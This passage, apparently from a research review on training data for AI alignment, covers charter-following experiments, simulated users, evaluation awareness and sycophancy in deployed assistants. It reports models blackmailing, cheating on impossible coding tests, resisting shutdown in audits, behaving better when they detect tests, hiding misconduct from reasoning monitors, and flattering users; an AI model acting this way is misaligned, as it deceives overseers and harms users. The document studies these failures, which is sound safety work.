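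To create the gap, the team wrote demonstrations in which five of the clauses decided the outcome but the other two, the weekly limit and the deferral rule, never did. Those two still appeared in the charter documents. Every model followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents. When one of the other two decided the case, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the right crew 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them. Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B did so 26% of the time without them and 37% with them. The documents helped, but GLM-4.5-Air still got nearly half of these cases wrong after training on 190 million tokens of them, counting repeats.

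Many of the documents also contained worked examples, which are close to demonstrations. When the team replaced the worked examples of the two missing clauses with general descriptions of the same total length, the gain shrank in both models, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use descriptions to teach what they can't demonstrate.

Results were worse in a second invented setting, a new version of the programming language Python. The team described its rules in documents, then demonstrated four of the rules but not another four. GLM-4.5-Air followed the undemonstrated rules in 75% of test problems before the demonstrations and in 50% after 1,024 training examples. For Gemma 4 12B, the rate fell from 48% to 9%. Baines and colleagues found the drop surprising, because the demonstrated programs never broke the undemonstrated rules. They were programs in which those rules didn't apply.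 Perhaps the models came to treat anything missing from the demonstrated programs as unusual in the language.

### When 2% of the examples decide the matter

A dataset can also cover every situation and still not show the reason for the response. The team made such a dataset by setting prices so that the charter's choice was always the cheapest crew, then tested the models on cases where a different crew was cheapest. In other versions, the charter's choice was not the cheapest crew in 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%). The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew in the test.

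| Documents used first | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| Ordinary text only | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| About profit | 5% | 38% | 0% |

(The scoring program couldn't read some of the answers, including 38% of those behind the last figure.)

In the first column, as supporters of document training would hope, the same ambiguous demonstrations produced either a charter-following clerk or a profit-seeking one, depending on the documents that came before. Worked examples mattered here too. In Gemma 3 12B, documents with worked examples raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents without them raised it only to 37%.

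Contrary examples easily remove that effect, as the last column shows. With 164 of them, charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and using about five times as many charter documents raised it only to 17%. The model also became more sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more readily when following it cost more.

That 2% can influence the model more than its share suggests. A clerk who pursues profit gets all 8,192 demonstrations right, while a clerk who follows the charter gets 164 wrong. Training can reduce the loss on those 164 by moving the model towards profit, and the other 8,028 don't counteract this because they fit both motives equally well.

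A small number of examples can also work in a developer's favour. In a model that had seen no charter documents, 164 examples favouring the charter raised charter-following from 37% to 77%. In Gemma 3 27B, charter-following reached 85% with these examples, compared with 75% with 190 million tokens of documents. A developer who can write a couple of hundred situations in which the right motive and the convenient one lead to different actions should probably do that before generating a library of documents.

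The two GLM models trained on charter documents knew the charter's clauses about equally well and expressed much the same preference for rules over profit, but one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. Questioning the second model would therefore not have revealed the damage. In a further test, the team trained a Gemma 4 model with reinforcement learning instead of SFT. The model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still picked the cheapest crew.

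### Why Anthropic's documents did better

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, where documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% and the benefit lasted through later training. The conflict is partly one of emphasis, because in both projects the documents helped but many failures remained. Differences in experimental design could explain the rest.

The constitution asks for values like honesty and concern for other people, which appear in many pretraining texts. A model that has learned these values can infer that blackmail is wrong even if no document mentions it. But nobody could infer from the rest of the charter that deferrals this quarter come before registry rank. The model has to remember that rule and apply it, so Dispatch is a hard test of whether documents teach arbitrary rules and a less direct test of whether they teach values.

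The training that followed the documents also differed. Anthropic's models went on to general chat data and, in some experiments, reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, which the constitution also encourages. Baines and colleagues deliberately added examples that conflicted with their documents, and they expect real training pipelines to contain some. Their demonstrations also gave no reasons. Adding stock phrases about the charter to the answers had little effect in the one smaller model where they tried it, but such phrases are much less informative than the careful explanations in Anthropic's advice data. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference in results, since Baines and colleagues used up to a billion tokens of documents, counting repeats, and Anthropic's largest reported set had about 350 million.

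Baines and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment that is much closer to Anthropic's. It trains a model on documents about its specification, then on nearly 10,000 demonstrations that include reasoning, and tests it on the public *Agentic Misalignment* scenarios. In Qwen2.5-32B, misconduct was 6% when every demonstration followed the specification. Replacing 2% of the responses with opposite ones raised it to 31%, compared with 65% in a model trained without the documents. At 20%, the documents no longer kept misconduct below the original model's 67%. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80% of the responses were contrary. The documents therefore protected against contrary examples when the subject was ordinary ethics, though a small share of such examples still increased misconduct considerably.

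OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. The company trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents (340 million tokens) about AIs that face a temptation and choose well, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. The documents helped on multiple-choice questions similar to the stories, but made no significant difference on average in tests where the model acted as an agent. A second model, trained on stories about AIs that choose badly, did about as well on most of the chat tests, but the model trained on good examples did best on the blackmail test.

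These documents described AIs in general and did not set out principles for the model itself. The model was not trained afterwards on demonstrations of good conduct that the documents could reinforce. That fits the conclusion of Baines and colleagues that documents work best alongside demonstrations that agree with them and leave little room for interpretation. However, they used a single training run for most of their conditions, and they expect leading companies to have better methods than the published ones they used.

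### How reasonable examples teach a bad habit

Google DeepMind tried to teach an early Gemini model "appropriate agency" with examples in which the user's question left out something important and the assistant sensibly asked about it. The training data included this situation too often, and the model asked for clarification of everything, even "What is 1+1?"

The loss explains the habit, much as it did for the garden secretary's emails. If every question in a dataset is unclear, always asking costs the model nothing. Now suppose that one question in ten is clear and the demonstration simply answers it. A model that ignores the difference does best by asking with a probability of 0.9, and its average loss on that choice is

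−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

With equal numbers of clear and unclear questions, the loss from ignoring the difference rises to 0.69. A model can bring this loss close to zero by learning to recognise clear questions. Someone who reviews the examples one by one will miss an imbalance in their proportions. Too many harmful requests can produce over-refusal in the same way.

A model can pick up odd behaviour from a tiny part of its training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced such behaviour in Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to its published training data. About 250 of its 940,000 examples correct a false premise about an invention, for instance by telling the user that James Watt did not invent the airplane. The trained model also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Those examples are less than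 0.03% of the data, but the relevant figure here is their share of the questions that ask when somebody invented something, and they presumably make up most of those.

To check the cause, the researchers trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Using fewer false claims made the models less likely to reject true ones, and so did adding true claims that the assistant accepts. The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every case.

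A model can also learn to associate a habit with a superficial feature such as vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody requested. Developers usually combine training data from many sources, each with its own purpose. They could miss the problem if they inspected only the coding dataset, because its vocabulary is unusual only in comparison with the rest of the data.

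Closed models have similar faults, although outsiders can't trace them to the training data. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

### Finding the patterns

Google DeepMind now runs a check in three passes on each generated dataset before training:

1. **Scan.** A language model reads several batches of examples and lists the structures, turns of phrase and behaviours that recur in each batch.
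2. **Cluster.** The pipeline merges the lists and keeps only patterns that appeared in more than one scan.
3. **Autorate.** For each remaining pattern, a language model goes through a larger sample and counts both loose and unmistakable matches.

In a common plot in the team's generated documents, a character criticises something Gemini did, then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The team suspects that so much criticism made the lesson less clear. In the chat data, the check found that more than 20% of examples opened with emotional validation and more than 20% with an immediate verdict on the user's premise. The team filtered out both kinds of opening in its experiments on delusions.

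Each filter reduced such openings in the trained model's answers by only about a fifth. The rest may come from examples the filter missed or from the ordinary data in the mix. The delusion score barely moved, so a developer who watched only that score would not have noticed that the model's style had changed.

Given a bad answer, Murray and colleagues' tool TURF describes what is wrong with it, finds the 1,000 closest matches among the training responses, and counts which features their prompts share. For the unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts in highly formal language. This pattern suggests a possible cause, but confirming it still requires retraining, as with the inventions. A companion tool, SURF, searches for bad answers by combining features of prompts, such as topic and tone, and returning to the combinations that cause the worst failures. It needs no access to the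 training data, so it also works on closed models.

### Mixing in ordinary data

Google DeepMind's other remedy was to mix the generated conversations with Gemini's ordinary SFT data. This worked much better than finishing the ordinary training first and then fine-tuning on generated data alone, which was more likely to make the model's behaviour collapse in strange ways. If a model starts asking for clarification of simple sums during a mixed run, its loss on the ordinary examples rises and training corrects the behaviour. A later stage with only generated conversations has no examples that would correct it. The model can also lose skills that those conversations never use, which is why some of the team's early models got worse at using tools.

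Ordinary training data can correct a model's habit only if it includes situations where the habit is wrong. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims about inventions despite training on more than 900,000 other examples, presumably because very few of them were questions about real inventors. To prevent this kind of error, a developer needs questions of the same form with the opposite answer, like the matched pairs in SIGMA.

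Ordinary data can also contain examples that contradict the demonstrations. Suppose a developer mixes demonstrations of honest advice with a large store of older chats, and in a few hundred of those chats the assistant flatters a user who is about to make a mistake. If the demonstrations rarely involve a user who wants to hear something untrue, the model may learn what to do when honesty and pleasing the user conflict only from those older chats. In Dispatch, 164 examples of that kind were enough to reverse what the model did, so the search for patterns has to include the ordinary data too.

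## Comparisons of invented and shared conversations with real use

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude revise its invented users' messages because they did not sound human. Other researchers have measured how much such users differ from real ones. Still others have compared conversations that people agreed to share with production traffic, the private conversations people have with a deployed assistant. Most of this work is about evaluation, meaning how well a set of conversations tests a model. Only one of the main studies in this section trained assistants and then tried them on people, so we have to infer most of what the others mean for training data.

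### Simulated users are too friendly

A user simulator is a language model that plays the user. Developers use simulators to test assistants over several turns and to generate longer training conversations, which are slow to write by hand. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with the users in 10,000 WildChat conversations, half about coding and half about writing.

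For each real conversation, a language model summarised what the user wanted. The simulator used this summary to pursue the same goal with an assistant, so every real conversation had a simulated counterpart. Another model then described how each user behaved, including how they asked for things, reacted to answers, gave background and addressed the assistant. The researchers converted these descriptions into embeddings and grouped them into 500 clusters, each representing one way of behaving.

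Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in cluster c, Q(c) the share of simulated ones, and M(c) the average of the two. The researchers' main measure of the gap, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

JS = ½ Σ P(c) log(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/M(c))

with both sums running over the clusters. It is zero if the two mixes are identical. The P term grows when real users do things that the simulator doesn't, and the Q term grows when the simulator does things that real users don't. If one real user in ten sends curt orders and the simulator never does, for example, that cluster alone adds ½ × 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.035.

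Real users also differ from one another, so the researchers compared the 10,000 conversations with those of other WildChat users who had similar goals. The resulting score is the lowest that a simulator could reasonably reach.

| Who plays the user | Gap, coding | Gap, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, a small model fine-tuned on real users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
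| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, chosen at random | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b, chosen at random | 0.251 | 0.401 |

(UserLM-8b learned from WildChat, which overlaps with the test conversations, so its scores are probably flattering.)

The researchers found that on coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for alternatives and rejected proposed fixes about as often as real users did. It rarely reproduced their terse messages and blunt orders, and it added greetings, farewells, thanks and enthusiasm that real users mostly leave out. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model came closer to real users than its 70-billion-parameter one, so a larger model does not reliably behave more like them.

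Mehri and colleagues' remedy is to use two simulators that behave differently and pick one at random for each conversation. The gain is modest, as the table shows. The best mixture for writing still has a gap about 20 times as large as the one between real users. Mixing also fails if the simulators are alike, and many are. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the gap was below 0.10, so a developer who adds a second model for variety may get much the same simulated users.

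A developer could easily miss these differences. When the researchers embedded the conversations directly, without first describing the behaviour in them, every simulator looked close to real users because the subjects and vocabulary matched. Yu and colleagues' private generator used message embeddings in this way to match its mix to real traffic. That method can correct the proportions of subjects in a dataset but may leave it full of unusually pleasant users.

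### Why a better prompt doesn't fix it

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, tried telling the simulator to be brief in conversational search, where a person looks for information over several turns. Their default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users.

They measured realism by training a classifier to tell simulated messages from real ones and reporting its AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen real one. A classifier that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the pair correctly scores 1.

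A classifier separated the default simulator's messages from real ones with an AUC of 0.88. With a one-line instruction to write about 12 words and skip the pleasantries, the AUC was above 0.9. An automatic search for better instructions lowered it only to about 0.85. Showing the simulator real messages as examples brought the average length to 12.3 words, almost exactly the real average. But a second, stronger classifier scored 0.94 on these messages, the same as on the default ones, so the classifiers were evidently using something other than length.

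Fine-tuning a small model on real messages worked much better. The AUC fell to 0.45 with the original classifier and 0.51 with the stronger one, both about chance level. Three people who read whole dialogues identified the default simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials. They identified the fine-tuned one in 4 to 11, fewer than the 15 expected by chance, so they often mistook it for the human.

The difference affected how well a search system appeared to work. On the harder of two collections, real users' queries found nothing relevant in 86% of turns. In those same turns, the default simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned simulator. Prompting for brevity removed only part of this bias. Real users left out details or phrased things in ways the search system handled badly, while the default simulator supplied good search terms. An assistant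 trained on conversations with such a simulator would get little practice at interpreting vague requests.

The "real users" in these results were the organisers of a public test collection, who wrote the messages for research, and the classifiers were tested on only 82 turns that the simulator had not trained on. The fine-tuned model learned to pass for a small group of people writing for a common purpose, which may be much easier than passing for members of the public.

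### Whether realistic users train better assistants

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how the choice of user simulator affects training. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, in simulated conversations of up to five exchanges. Two other models scored each conversation. The copies differed only in the simulator they talked to. One simulator was Qwen2.5-14B instructed to act as a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what WildChat users had written.

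The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original in 50.6% of choices, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original in 58.1% of choices, and to the role-play-trained assistant in 57.3%.

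An automated benchmark, WildBench, let the team compare more simulators:

| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% |
| Real first message, then role-play | 59.9% |
| Role-play with assigned personalities | 61.3% |
| The same, with a newer 32B model | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 14B model | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 32B model | 75.0% |

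WildBench's tasks and the fine-tuned simulators' training data both come from WildChat, so the benchmark probably favours those simulators. The user study had no such overlap, and its gains were smaller. Using a larger fine-tuned simulator clearly helped, but the gain from using a larger role-playing model was within the margin of error.

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator seems to have learned to please one kind of user. It scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing one, which was not used in its training. On WildBench, its advantage was largest in creative writing, role-play and editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where a correct answer matters more than how the assistant handles the user.

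This is the best evidence in this section that unrealistic users make worse training data, but it concerns helpfulness in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found no clear effect on misconduct when they skipped the revision that made users' messages sound human. The two results are compatible, since a single piece of ethical advice may teach the same lesson whether the question is stiff or natural, while an assistant that has to help someone over five turns needs practice with people who are curt or change their minds. Suh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the assistant's replies shape what the user does next. In SFT the replies are fixed in advance, and none of these studies repeated the comparison with it.

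### Which conversations look like tests

A model can also detect that a conversation is artificial. If it infers that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave better than it would in real use.

Williams and colleagues compared handcrafted tests with production traffic and with replayed conversations. To make a replay, they took a real ChatGPT conversation up to one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in all three conditions, and a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each result came from a test.

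OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that a judge labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of handcrafted tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and 5.1% of replays. The production conversations the judge mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for metagaming, their term for thinking about how somebody will grade or monitor the answer. It appeared in 62% to 76% of alignment test runs and 0.12% of production conversations. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test were rarer, appearing in 1.2% to 26.8% of those runs and 0.018% of production conversations. For replays, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their production values.

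The 98.9% figure is limited evidence about invented demonstrations because the handcrafted tests included competition mathematics and coding benchmarks, and the judge mostly relied on obvious signs of format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The garden secretary's message about plot 14 has neither. Williams and colleagues didn't include a set of invented but ordinary chats, which would be the most informative comparison for invented demonstrations.

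Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute came closer to that comparison in coding. Their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the setting, such as a fake tool or an implausible user. They summarised real coding tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a model act out those tasks in a carefully built imitation of Claude Code. When asked to pick the test from a pair of transcripts, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models recognised the test even in the improved setting when the task itself offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

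### Adding real tools and system prompts

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried to make audits more realistic by using material from real use. They used Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits. In Petri, one model invents a situation and plays the user and the tools, while another model responds. They gave the inventing model a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt.

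The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which a judge, shown one audit transcript and one real transcript, mistakes the real one for the audit. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge can't tell them apart. In audits that tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible test, the real materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

The same materials helped little with a scenario in which the model learns that it will be shut down and could prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero with the original scenario. Rewriting the scenario in more realistic detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. The plot probably kept it from rising further.

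Kissane and colleagues also had the judge compare real transcripts with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to pick the harmful WildChat requests as tests than the coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. A request can therefore look like a test because it is dangerous, whoever wrote it, so a developer can't make every important scenario look ordinary without removing what makes it important.

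Human ratings of realism have a similar difficulty. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people gave 100 machine-written scenarios an average plausibility score of 3.86. The paper calls this moderate and attributes it partly to the deliberate attacks among the scenarios, but real attacks presumably look odd to most people too.

### What recent system cards report

In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to the system card (quoted in Willison, 2025). The problem has continued in newer models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's evaluation awareness as significant and adds that the model doesn't always put it into words. Anthropic also reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that the model mentions being tested significantly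 more often than earlier models did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a rerun of 54,218 real coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, with another model simulating the tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the reruns, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Starting from real tasks no longer keeps evaluation awareness as low as it is in production, at least for this model and this kind of work.

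Even so, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested, the difference was about 57%. It should have shrunk if Astra had behaved better only because it noticed the tests. This is useful evidence, but it can't rule out suspicion that Astra never wrote down. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to, can sometimes hide misconduct from monitors that read its reasoning.

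### The inference about training

These studies show that models recognise many artificial tests, and other experiments show that this recognition can affect how they behave. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), misbehaviour reliably increased when OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, removed a model's awareness of being tested from its reasoning. Anthropic found a smaller and less consistent effect when it suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

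Some people also conclude that training on artificial scenarios teaches a model to behave well only when a scene looks artificial. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. If every demonstration with a serious temptation looks staged, "behave well" and "behave well when the scene looks staged" fit the data equally well. The same was true of following the charter and picking the cheapest crew for Baines and colleagues' shipping clerk.

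Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, describe the related risk that a model could get through alignment training by working out what the graders want, without reasoning about users' interests or OpenAI's Model Spec. Between the end of OpenAI o3's training in general skills and its release, metagaming barely fell in a staged test with an impossible coding task, from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. In another test, about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the second result means that o3 had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped mentioning the graders.

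Their data also weaken one argument for the inference. In o3, explicit awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during training in general skills, before any safety or alignment training. A model can evidently learn to spot artificial safety scenarios without training on them, so its ability to spot them doesn't show that such training was the cause.

The closest experimental support comes from research on harmful training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on bad examples, such as insecure code, either mixed with harmless data or followed by it. These models passed the usual evaluations but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the bad examples. Fine-tuning can therefore tie behaviour to features of the context, and ordinary tests can miss the connection. However, this result concerns bad behaviour learned from bad examples, so it does not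 show whether good behaviour learned from artificial scenarios would fail elsewhere.

However, Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when their audits became more realistic, which is some evidence that its honesty did not depend heavily on the scene looking fake. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more as realism increased, though with wide margins of error, and even the improved audits fooled the judge in only a third of pairs. The researchers suggest that behaviour might change only once a model is nearly certain that the situation is real.

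None of these studies tests the inference directly. A direct test would place the same dilemmas and good answers in two sets of scenes, one crude and the other built from real system prompts, tools and users' wording. Researchers would train a copy of the same model on each set, then replay real conversations with both copies. If the copy trained on crude scenes behaved well in artificial tests but worse in the replays, that would support the inference. For now, the inference describes a plausible risk, which is a good reason to vary how scenes look.

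### How well shared conversations predict private ones

Real conversations can also be unrepresentative, depending on how people chose them. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", production conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues used this set and an even sample of replayed traffic, both from real users, to predict whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with a new model. Among kinds whose rate changed by at least half, predictions from the replayed traffic had the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from the challenging prompts. The latter were little better than guessing, probably because people had selected the prompts for difficulty.

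The replays' predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, but were sometimes far worse. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was 21 times too low. Overall for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better on average than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, partly because the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour had changed little.

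Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat. They sampled about 100,000 of its conversations and had five OpenAI models write new final replies. A grader counted 19 kinds of failure, including sexual content and false claims of having done work. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the failure rates with those in production.

They found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. This is a wide margin, since a prediction of 20 failures in 100,000 replies could mean a true figure of 2 or 220. But the true rates covered four orders of magnitude, so predictions from WildChat could still separate common failures from rare ones. WildChat could also be used to detect new failures. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at about the rate seen in production, although the original conversations came from models that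 didn't do this.

For six kinds of failure, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. These failures, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, mainly concern tools and longer tasks. WildChat has little material for testing them. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only said hello.

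### Why a synthetic audit gave the same ranking

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared this ranking with a published one from Petri, whose audits are wholly synthetic and test for serious misconduct such as deception or escaping oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 is perfect agreement.

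This is surprising, because one method uses short, everyday chats from 2023 and 2024 and the other uses invented plots. Everyday behaviour might reveal a general disposition that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, ordinary conversations would be more informative about serious misconduct than they look, and invented scenarios would measure a disposition that also exists outside them.

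Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up, going along with bad requests or refusing good ones. Both rankings would then measure general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about rare, serious failures. They don't know which explanation is right. Ranking the models again on only Petri's most serious failures would help to show which is.

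The cautious explanation seems safer to assume. Newer models tended to do better on both measures, and a shared trend over time can produce a high correlation even between tests of different things. The researchers also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri ranking from release dates. Even if both measures agree on which of two models is better, that does not make the conversations interchangeable as training data.

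### From testing to training data

Getting the proportions of a dataset right matters more for testing than for training. Developers need roughly the right proportions to predict how often a model will fail. In training, a model still learns something from a kind of request that has a tenth of its proper share, and developers can add more examples. Predictions based on WildChat are imprecise for ordinary chat, but this is no great obstacle to training on it. Its shortage of conversations with tools is more serious, because developers can't give more weight to examples that don't exist. Any dataset that relies on WildChat for realism has the same problem.

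For longer conversations, the easiest improvement Suh and colleagues tested was to begin with a real user's first message. Fine-tuning the simulator on real user data worked better, but it brings back the risk that a model will repeat private details. A developer could train the simulator with differential privacy, as Yu and colleagues trained their generator, although the added noise might remove some of the habits that make the simulated users realistic.

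Developers should also be careful about using a model's suspicion to filter scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues treat a refusal as a sign that a scenario is far-fetched, which is sensible for a badly written draft, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged real harmful requests to be less realistic than routine coding. A filter that removed every scenario a model took for a test would discard some real emergencies and threats along with the bad fiction, leaving the model with no demonstration of what to do when an alarming message is genuine.

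## Evidence from deployed assistants: relationship advice and mental health

The developer of a deployed assistant can look for bad answers in real use, build training data to address them, and check whether the next model does better. Two published accounts describe all three steps, one for relationship advice and one for mental health. In both, the problem came from what people actually asked, which an invented test cannot guarantee. But so much else changed between models that neither account can isolate the effect of the new data.

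### From relationship chats to new scenarios

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) starts from a random sample of one million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Limiting the sample to unique users left about 639,000. A classifier identified about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, rather than asking for facts or general opinions.

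Another classifier measured sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them more than is warranted. It checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The researchers concentrated on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. They made up 12% of guidance conversations and, if these percentages are right, about a third of the sycophantic ones.

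One common fault was declaring the other person wrong after hearing only the user's side. Another was helping users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked for that reading. The same problem arises with the daughter who is looking after her father. Her brother may have reasons for selling the house that she has not mentioned, and an assistant that called him greedy would please her but make the quarrel worse.

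Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic treats pushback as an important reason for the higher sycophancy rate in relationship conversations, which is 16 points above the average. But if pushback adds nine points to the rate, six more conversations with pushback in every hundred would explain only about half a point of that difference. Pushback may increase sycophancy more when Claude has heard only one side, as Anthropic suggests. One-sided stories probably also cause a good deal of sycophancy by themselves.

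The researchers next identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophantic answers, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built invented relationship scenarios around them. Only the pattern has to come from real users. A developer can invent the rest, including the couple and their quarrel. In a scenario about the daughter, for example, she might answer a balanced reply with "so you're on his side" and five more stories about her brother. A user simulator that thanks the assistant for every answer would be unlikely to write that message.

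### Graded answers instead of demonstrations

Claude wrote two answers to each of these scenarios, with no fixed response to copy, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. Training on grades generally makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, though Anthropic doesn't describe the exact method it used here.

The difference from SFT affects what a scenario has to do. In SFT, a good response can teach the model something even if the model would never have written it. With graded answers, the model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes, but a pair of equally good or equally bad answers gives it little to learn from. Suppose that the model flatters the user with probability p each time it answers a scenario. The probability that exactly one of its two answers is flattering is

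2p(1 − p)

This is about 16% when p is 9%, the rate for guidance conversations in general, and 38% when p is 25%, the rate for relationships. It peaks at 50%, when the model flatters half the time. Scenarios built around Claude's known weaknesses should therefore produce more useful comparisons than a random sample of advice requests. Finer grades could also separate two answers when both flatter the user or neither does. If the model flatters the user every time, a demonstration would probably work better, because it can supply the answer that the model never writes.

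The method also depends on the grader's judgement. If the grading instance of Claude tends to reassure too much, it will reward the fault the scenarios were meant to correct.

### Half the rate, but no control

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations about personal guidance that users had shared through the feedback button, choosing ones in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. The new models continued these conversations as if the earlier replies were their own, a method called prefilling. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so changing course midway is harder for it than answering well from the start.

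Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Claude Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. It was also less sycophantic across guidance as a whole, and Claude Mythos Preview improved similarly. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

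The company says it can't attribute the improvement to the new scenarios, because many things change between generations of a model. Isolating their effect would require a control, a second copy of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the relationship scenarios. Without one, the improvement in other domains is also ambiguous. The model may have applied what it learned about relationships to careers and money, or another change in training may have reduced sycophancy everywhere.

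The choice of test conversations could also exaggerate the gain. If they included some in which Opus 4.6 had failed, the selection would disadvantage that model, and a new model could score better without being better on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, although the researchers checked a small subset by hand. The researchers also can't tell from transcripts whether anyone acted on the advice, or whether the franker answers led to better decisions.

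### Clinicians and ChatGPT

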